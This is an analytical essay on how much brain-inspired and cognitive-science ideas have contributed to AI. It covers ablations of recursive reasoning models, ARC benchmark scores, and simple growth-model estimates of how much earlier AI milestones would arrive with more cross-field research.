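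One brain-inspired part helped a lot, but ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined repeated passes with a way of deciding when to stop. The shortcut in learning, which Wang and colleagues defended as closer to how brains work, was the most harmful of the three. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it only on Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles, so the harm may be larger or smaller in other tests.

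Two states also worked better than one or seven. The TRM's accuracy on Sudoku fell to 71.9 percent when a single state held both its notes and its answer, and to 77.6 percent with seven states. This fits the plain explanation better than the biological one, because a solver needs an answer and some notes, while a hierarchy could have any number of levels.

Later work mostly supports the view that the loop matters more than the hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes most of the HRM's gains to recurrence, the repeated use of the same layers, and gets strong ARC results from an ordinary transformer in a loop. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), the HRM and two looped transformers all moved steadily closer to the right answer over 16 steps, while models without such a loop got no closer. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) keeps the idea of different speeds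 in a reduced form. It has one state and replaces the second with slow and fast running averages of the first, which need no weights of their own.

Even the loop may not be essential for the ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and matched both the HRM and the TRM. Much of the TRM's score also depends on factors other than the loop. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle adds 10.75 points, and that accuracy falls to zero without the puzzle's label.

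All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the TRM got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau added layers. The tests therefore don't show whether the same loop would help a large language model.

### Memory systems

Designers of memory systems for language models often cite psychology or neuroscience. *From RAG to Memory* (Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, a system based on the theory that the hippocampus keeps an index to memories stored in the cortex. It uses a language model to extract facts from documents and link them in a graph, which serves as the index. To answer a question, it starts from the most relevant facts and follows the links to related ones. On questions that require connecting several facts, HippoRAG 2 did 7 percent better than the best conventional search method.

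The division of labour came from the theory of the hippocampus, but the method for following links is a version of PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages. Earlier systems that linked facts in graphs had done worse than conventional search on simple factual questions. HippoRAG 2 overcame this by tying the graph more closely to the original text and using the language model more during the search, neither of which came from the brain.

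Titans, a design by the Google researchers Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, uses the observation that people remember surprising events best. As the model reads, a small memory network changes its own weights, more so when the text is unexpected, and gradually forgets. In the team's ablations, every part of the memory helped, and forgetting helped most. Gavriel Di Nepi, Federico Siciliano and Fabrizio Silvestri independently rebuilt the system in *Titans Revisited* (2025). Their version did not always beat established models, but adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone.

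This is one of the better results for a brain-inspired component, because researchers outside the team confirmed it against a control. But the mechanism is ordinary machine learning. Engineers have long trained networks by changing their weights in proportion to the error, and shrunk the weights a little at each step to prevent overfitting. The analogy with human memory may have helped the team see a new use for both methods.

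### Spiking networks and energy

Neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and spiking networks copy this. Their advocates mainly promise energy savings, so accuracy alone is not a suitable test. Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed three years of experiments on the company's neuromorphic chip in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (2021). Conventional networks converted to run on the chip showed little or no benefit. Networks that relied on feedback, precise spike timing and sparse activity performed some computations with orders of magnitude less energy and delay than conventional hardware. Copying the brain more closely helped here, but the gains were on specialised problems, not on the tasks that language models perform.

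Energy comparisons also depend on the baseline. Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong (2024), in *Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks*, argue that engineers should compare a spiking network with an ordinary network that uses numbers of the same precision. A neuron that can spike up to seven times can send eight values, from zero to seven, as many as a 3-bit number can. Yan and colleagues also counted the energy for moving data, which many earlier estimates left out.

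On typical neuromorphic hardware, a spiking network run for five to ten time steps saved energy only if its neurons fired in fewer than 6.4 percent of the steps. With seven steps, that is less than one spike for every two neurons. The brain is far below this limit, but artificial spiking networks often exceed it. Yan, Bai and Wong still found spiking networks promising for small devices, calculating that a well-designed one could nearly double a smartwatch's battery life.

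### The dispute over grid cells

Some researchers instead argue from machines to brains. If a network that learns a task develops units that behave like an animal's neurons, evolution and engineering may have produced the same solution. The best-known example involves grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of the points that form a regular triangular grid across its surroundings.

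In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a network to track position from speed and direction. Some of its units developed grid-like patterns, though only when the team switched off random units during training. An artificial agent that used this network navigated virtual mazes better than agents without it. The agent did worse when the team silenced the most grid-like units than when they silenced others, which is evidence that the brain-inspired part helped.

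In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete questioned whether grid cells arise by themselves. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned to do so, but few developed grid-like units, and those units depended on particular choices about the signal the networks were trained to produce. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which signals would lead to grids.

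Both sides accept that the result depends on the training signal. Most networks could track their position without grid cells, which matters for AI because it means grid cells are one solution among several. DeepMind's agents show that grid cells can still be a good solution, at least for navigating mazes.

### Cognitive science as a source of tests

Cognitive science has also supplied AI with tests. The puzzles that made the HRM famous come from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Chollet argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge.

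To make the comparison with people fair, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke call core knowledge, which infants seem to have from very early on. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with simple counting and geometry. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

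For five years, machines struggled with these puzzles, which people found easy. Then OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second. The TRM had scored 7.8 percent on the second version a year earlier, though with far less data and computation.

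ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need when they first play, so it rewards quick learning. Lake and colleagues drew a similar contrast in 2017 between people and machines learning an Atari game.

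The table shows how quickly the scores rose. The March and early July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the late July figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
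| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the 79 percent figure for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2 percent from the December results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

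Better memory accounts for a gap of about 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. Engineers closed the gap by saving the model's earlier reasoning, without changing its weights, so the gap is not strong evidence that AI needs something like the brain's memory systems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol.

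### What the scores say about brain-derived methods

In 2025, Wang and colleagues called step-by-step reasoning in words "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution" and proposed the brain as a blueprint for something better. A year later, models that reason in words scored close to the maximum on the puzzles where the HRM had beaten some of them. Their publicly known methods also draw little on neuroscience. ARC Prize gave its first mid-contest award for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open language model that tackles each game by writing and running Python code.

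*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, whose agents run on an open language model. The agents test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. On the public leaderboards, the entry scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many complementary choices, none of them decisive.

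Cognitive scientists may still have been right about what a solver has to do. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Lake and colleagues had argued that people learn quickly by building models of how things work. If this reading is right, training produced the ability that cognitive scientists predicted machines would need, without anyone programming it in.

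Marcus adds that outsiders don't know how the system works, which limits what anyone can conclude from its scores. OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description so broad that it could include ideas from neuroscience. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributes Claude Opus 5's jump to 30 percent to stronger logical reasoning, but this doesn't identify the training methods that produced the improvement. The open entries are better evidence because anyone can inspect how they work, but they too start from language models whose developers rarely publish everything about their training.

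One entry did build cognitive science into its design. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. Its design draws on global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the mind share their results through a common workspace. AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The best contest entries of 2025 had similar scores but cost more than 5,000 times as much. AlexNot is far behind the leading models, but its result suggests that ideas from cognitive science can still help when computation is scarce.

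The ARC scores barely address the main complaints of Zador and colleagues. The games require no body and are too short to test whether a system can keep learning for months. The score counts actions but not the energy a model uses or the text it was trained on. ARC Prize spent $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. Brain-inspired methods have more room to show an advantage among systems that learn the puzzles from scratch. The only such system that Faisal mentions, a model with 76 million weights, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while the winner scored 91.25 percent on the contest's private puzzles.

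## How much faster would AI move with more ideas from other fields?

Tests of existing brain-inspired designs don't rule out that a future idea from neuroscience or another field will do much better. A forecast of what such ideas would add has to start from how fast AI is already improving, because some of the advances they could speed up would happen soon anyway.

### The present pace

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new system needs to match an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then fitted the equation

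C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computation that went into training it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. That saves a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so each year developers needed about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability.

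The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which Llama generation k comes from. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a threefold yearly gain. Patel and Han's small-scale pretraining experiments imply only 57 percent a year.

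Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

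These two statements are compatible because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, not only to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work. Other fields could supply AI with more ideas, but researchers would still have to wait for computing power to test them.

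### Ten percent more productive research

Suppose that closer contact with other fields made all AI research 10 percent more productive, permanently. The idea production function, which relates progress to research effort and to the difficulty of finding new ideas, can turn this into a date. Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, S is research effort, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as A rises. When A grows at a steady rate g, its level is

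A = (θ S^λ / g)^(1/β)

The long-run growth rate g depends on how fast S grows, not on θ. A 10 percent rise in θ therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, and A ends up 1.1^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been.

If β is 1, algorithms end up 10 percent more efficient than they would have been. When efficiency grows sixfold a year, a 10 percent gain takes ln(1.1) / ln(6) = 0.053 years, so each later milestone arrives about 19 days early. If β is 0.5, algorithms end up 21 percent more efficient, because 1.1² is 1.21, and milestones arrive about 39 days early.

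The head start builds up gradually. The pace first jumps from sixfold to about 7.2-fold a year (6^1.1), then falls back. Half of the head start arrives within about five months if β is 1, or nine months if β is 0.5. The same 10 percent boost brought technology in the whole economy forward by 1.8 years. It brings AI forward by only weeks, because companies are expanding their research so fast that they would soon make up a 10 percent difference without outside help.

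The table shows the head start for other estimates of the pace.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Head start if β is 1 | Head start if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 77 days | 154 days |
| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* | 32 days | 63 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 19 days | 39 days |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 16 days | 32 days |

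There is some evidence on β. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common measure, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If λ is 1, r equals 1/β.

We can estimate how fast the inputs grow with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, cites this formula and says that computing power is tripling every year. That alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. If labour, including the help researchers get from AI, also doubles each year (an assumed figure), total input grows 2.4-fold. If 2.4-fold input yields sixfold progress, r is about 2 and β about 0.5, so 39 days is a better guess than 19.

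The uncertainty about the pace then matters less than it appears to from the table. The head start equals ln(1.1) divided by the growth rate of research input. If input grows 2.4-fold a year, it is about 40 days whether algorithms improve threefold or ninefold, because a slower pace from the same input means a higher β.

### Assumptions that change the answer

More ideas from other fields would probably speed up AI progress by less than 10 percent. If cognitive science got all the credit for the mixture-of-experts design, it would account for about 9 percent of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, and that came from existing contact between the fields. To speed up progress by 10 percent, more contact would have to contribute about that much again, on top of what AI already borrows.

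The calculation also assumes that outside ideas make both researchers and experiments more productive. If they make researchers 10 percent more productive but leave experiments no more productive, Greenblatt's formula gives a factor of 1.1^0.55, a gain of about 5 percent, and the head start falls from 39 days to about 21. Outside ideas could still save computing power by helping researchers decide which experiments to skip, a benefit Hassabis and colleagues called validation.

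Developers also improve AI by training larger models, so a lead in algorithms saves fewer days than it would if algorithms were the only source of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which algorithms accounted for about 0.3. By those figures, the 39 days saved falls to about 21. The reduction is smaller if Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress.

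The head start would be longer if outside ideas raised research productivity by far more than in this example. Doubling productivity would bring milestones forward by about five months if β is 1 and nine months if β is 0.5.

The formula also assumes that research effort grows independently of AI's abilities. Once AI systems do much of the research, better algorithms add to that effort, and in many models progress then feeds on itself if r is above 1. A 10 percent rise in θ would then speed up the whole course of progress by 10 percent, shortening the remaining time by one-eleventh. The same holds if ideas never get harder to find and research effort stays constant. One-eleventh is about five and a half months if advanced AI is five years away, and about two months if it is two years away. As long as research effort doesn't shrink, a 10 percent rise in θ cannot shorten the remaining time by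 more than one-eleventh.

### If present methods lack an ingredient

Zador and colleagues could accept all this arithmetic and still reject the forecast, because it depends on present methods eventually producing advanced AI. If advanced AI needs something those methods cannot provide, such as a way to keep learning for years without forgetting, and only brain research can show how to build it, then algorithms could become ten or a hundred times more efficient without producing advanced AI. In that case, advanced AI would arrive a year earlier for every year sooner that neuroscientists made the necessary discovery.

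AI would depend on brain research for a missing ability only if scaling and refinement failed to produce it, brain research revealed it, and engineers found no other route in the meantime. Given AI's history, the last condition is the hardest to meet, since engineers developed backpropagation, temporal-difference learning and the transformer without copying a specific finding about the brain. Convolutional networks are the clearest exception.

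There is little sign yet that present methods are about to stall. METR examined research at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether a bottleneck will appear in five years, roughly when the more ambitious brain-inspired designs are due.

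But a single new method can change the pace. The closest recent example is test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it works on an answer, usually by letting it write out long chains of reasoning. Tillman thinks it has probably sped up general progress (*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, 2026). Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models grew by 0.352 units a year before about April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, nearly twice as fast.

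The timing does not fit perfectly, because the break came some months before the first reasoning models. The detection method also found accelerations in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none. Even if reasoning models did cause the speed-up, the idea behind them came from within AI. That would show that a missing idea can matter a great deal, but not that brain research will supply the next one.

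### From finding to use

AI researchers have usually taken 15 years or more to adopt ideas published in other fields. The delay could be shorter today because companies have more money and staff to try them.

But testing ideas has become harder in one respect. Davidson explains that many algorithmic improvements depend on scale, and gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A university lab that tests a brain-inspired component on a small model could therefore discard one that would be valuable at full scale. Conversely, a component that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

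The delay between a discovery and its use matters because it gives engineers time to find a substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuroscientists would discover the missing ingredient in ten years, or in five with extra funding, and that engineers need another five years to build it into a working system. The funding would make the ingredient ready in year 10 instead of year 15. But if engineers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a substitute, there is only a 35 percent chance that nobody has found one by year 10, and the average gain is about 16 months. If the delay is 15 years, the ingredient is ready in year 20 instead of year 25, and the average gain is less than six months.

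### Weighing the two cases

A forecaster who is unsure whether an ingredient is missing can weight each case by its probability. The table does this, using 39 days for the ordinary case and the invented figures above for the missing-ingredient case. The first column gives the chance that advanced AI needs something that neuroscientists would find within those ten years.

| Chance that an ingredient is missing | Average gain with a 5-year delay | Average gain with a 15-year delay |
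|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 days | 40 days |
| 10% | 84 days | 52 days |
| 50% | 267 days | 106 days |

For example, a 10 percent chance with a five-year delay gives an average gain of 0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 495, or about 84 days. More than half of this average comes from an unlikely event. In nine cases out of ten, the gain is 39 days. In most of the remaining cases it is zero, because engineers find a substitute first, but there is about a 3.5 percent chance that the funding brings advanced AI forward by up to five years. The median gain is therefore about six weeks, and quoting only the average or only the median hides how much the outcomes vary.

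Sceptics of neuroscience's value to AI, such as Christiano, would presumably choose a row near the top of this table, and Zador and colleagues one near the bottom. It is just as uncertain whether extra funding could bring a discovery forward by five years, and the record of the Human Brain Project gives little reason to assume it could. If funding brought the discovery forward by only one year, the average gain in the missing-ingredient case with a five-year delay would fall to less than three months.

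### AI systems that have read every field

Supporters of convergence want teams whose members know different literatures. Language models have learned from the literatures of nearly all fields, so they might do some of what such teams do. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics, because mathematicians can check the answers.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). The problem is to find how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős believed that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Many mathematicians considered the counterexample the most significant result by AI up to that time, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps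 cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The problem belongs to geometry, but Erdős built his best examples from square grids and counted the distances with number theory, so a solver who knows both subjects has an advantage.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. The 372 problems came from most broad areas of mathematics (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), a wider range than any human team covers. The model solved 63 percent of them in full and special cases of another 27 percent, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

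A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives direct evidence that an OpenAI model carried a method between distant areas. Sauer often uses a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. The construction replaces a manifold, a space that can curve in many dimensions, with another kind of object that is sometimes easier to handle. He found this trick, along with a paper of his that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". People had already used the idea outside ergodic theory, and the model found other places where it works. This is one case, but finding such uses is a large part of what people hope to get from mixed teams.

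The total number of solved problems has also risen steeply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. AI solved some of them alone, and people who relied heavily on AI solved others. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the surge does not come only from quick searches for counterexamples. The count does not show how many solutions combined ideas from different areas of mathematics.

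### Can AI systems do the same for AI research?

Mathematicians can often check a proof by computer, but AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so success in mathematics may carry over only partly to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate doesn't show how much of this work involved ideas from other fields.

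Outside evaluators have also found that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Lorica, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to buy them more computing power.

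If the pace has doubled, AI assistance has added roughly 80 percent to it by METR's estimate and under 50 percent by Tadepalli's. Both are well above the 10 percent assumed for ideas from other fields in the worked example.

AI at first helped mostly with carrying out research, not with deciding what to try. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5, though others at METR dispute this. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.7, because the computing power for experiments has not grown to match.

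Picking one promising idea from another field out of thousands takes research judgment, and recent tests suggest that AI systems' judgment is still weak. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models averaged 65 percent of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

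In Weitzman's theory, all invention combines existing ideas, so AI systems' reuse of them is not a serious weakness. Their reliance on first attempts and failure to spot key findings matter more, because Weitzman expected progress to depend on how well people sift the possible combinations. AI systems have made it much easier to look for combinations and, in mathematics, to test them. In AI research, people still seem to do much of the work of choosing which ones to pursue.

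Language models change what cross-field teams can add to AI research. AI has mostly borrowed mature ideas from other fields, and a language model is most likely to have learned those already. A neuroscientist who joins an AI laboratory to pass on textbook knowledge may therefore duplicate what a model can provide. New experiments on brains are harder to replace, because AI systems cannot supply findings that nobody has made.

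AI systems could also make engineers more likely to find a substitute for the missing ingredient. If they raised the chance from 10 to 30 percent a year, and a neuroscience finding took five years to be used in AI, the average gain from earlier brain research would fall from 16 months to about 24 days. AI agents may also shorten that delay, since they can build and test a new idea as soon as neuroscientists publish it. With a one-year delay and the same 30 percent chance, the average gain would be about 100 days.
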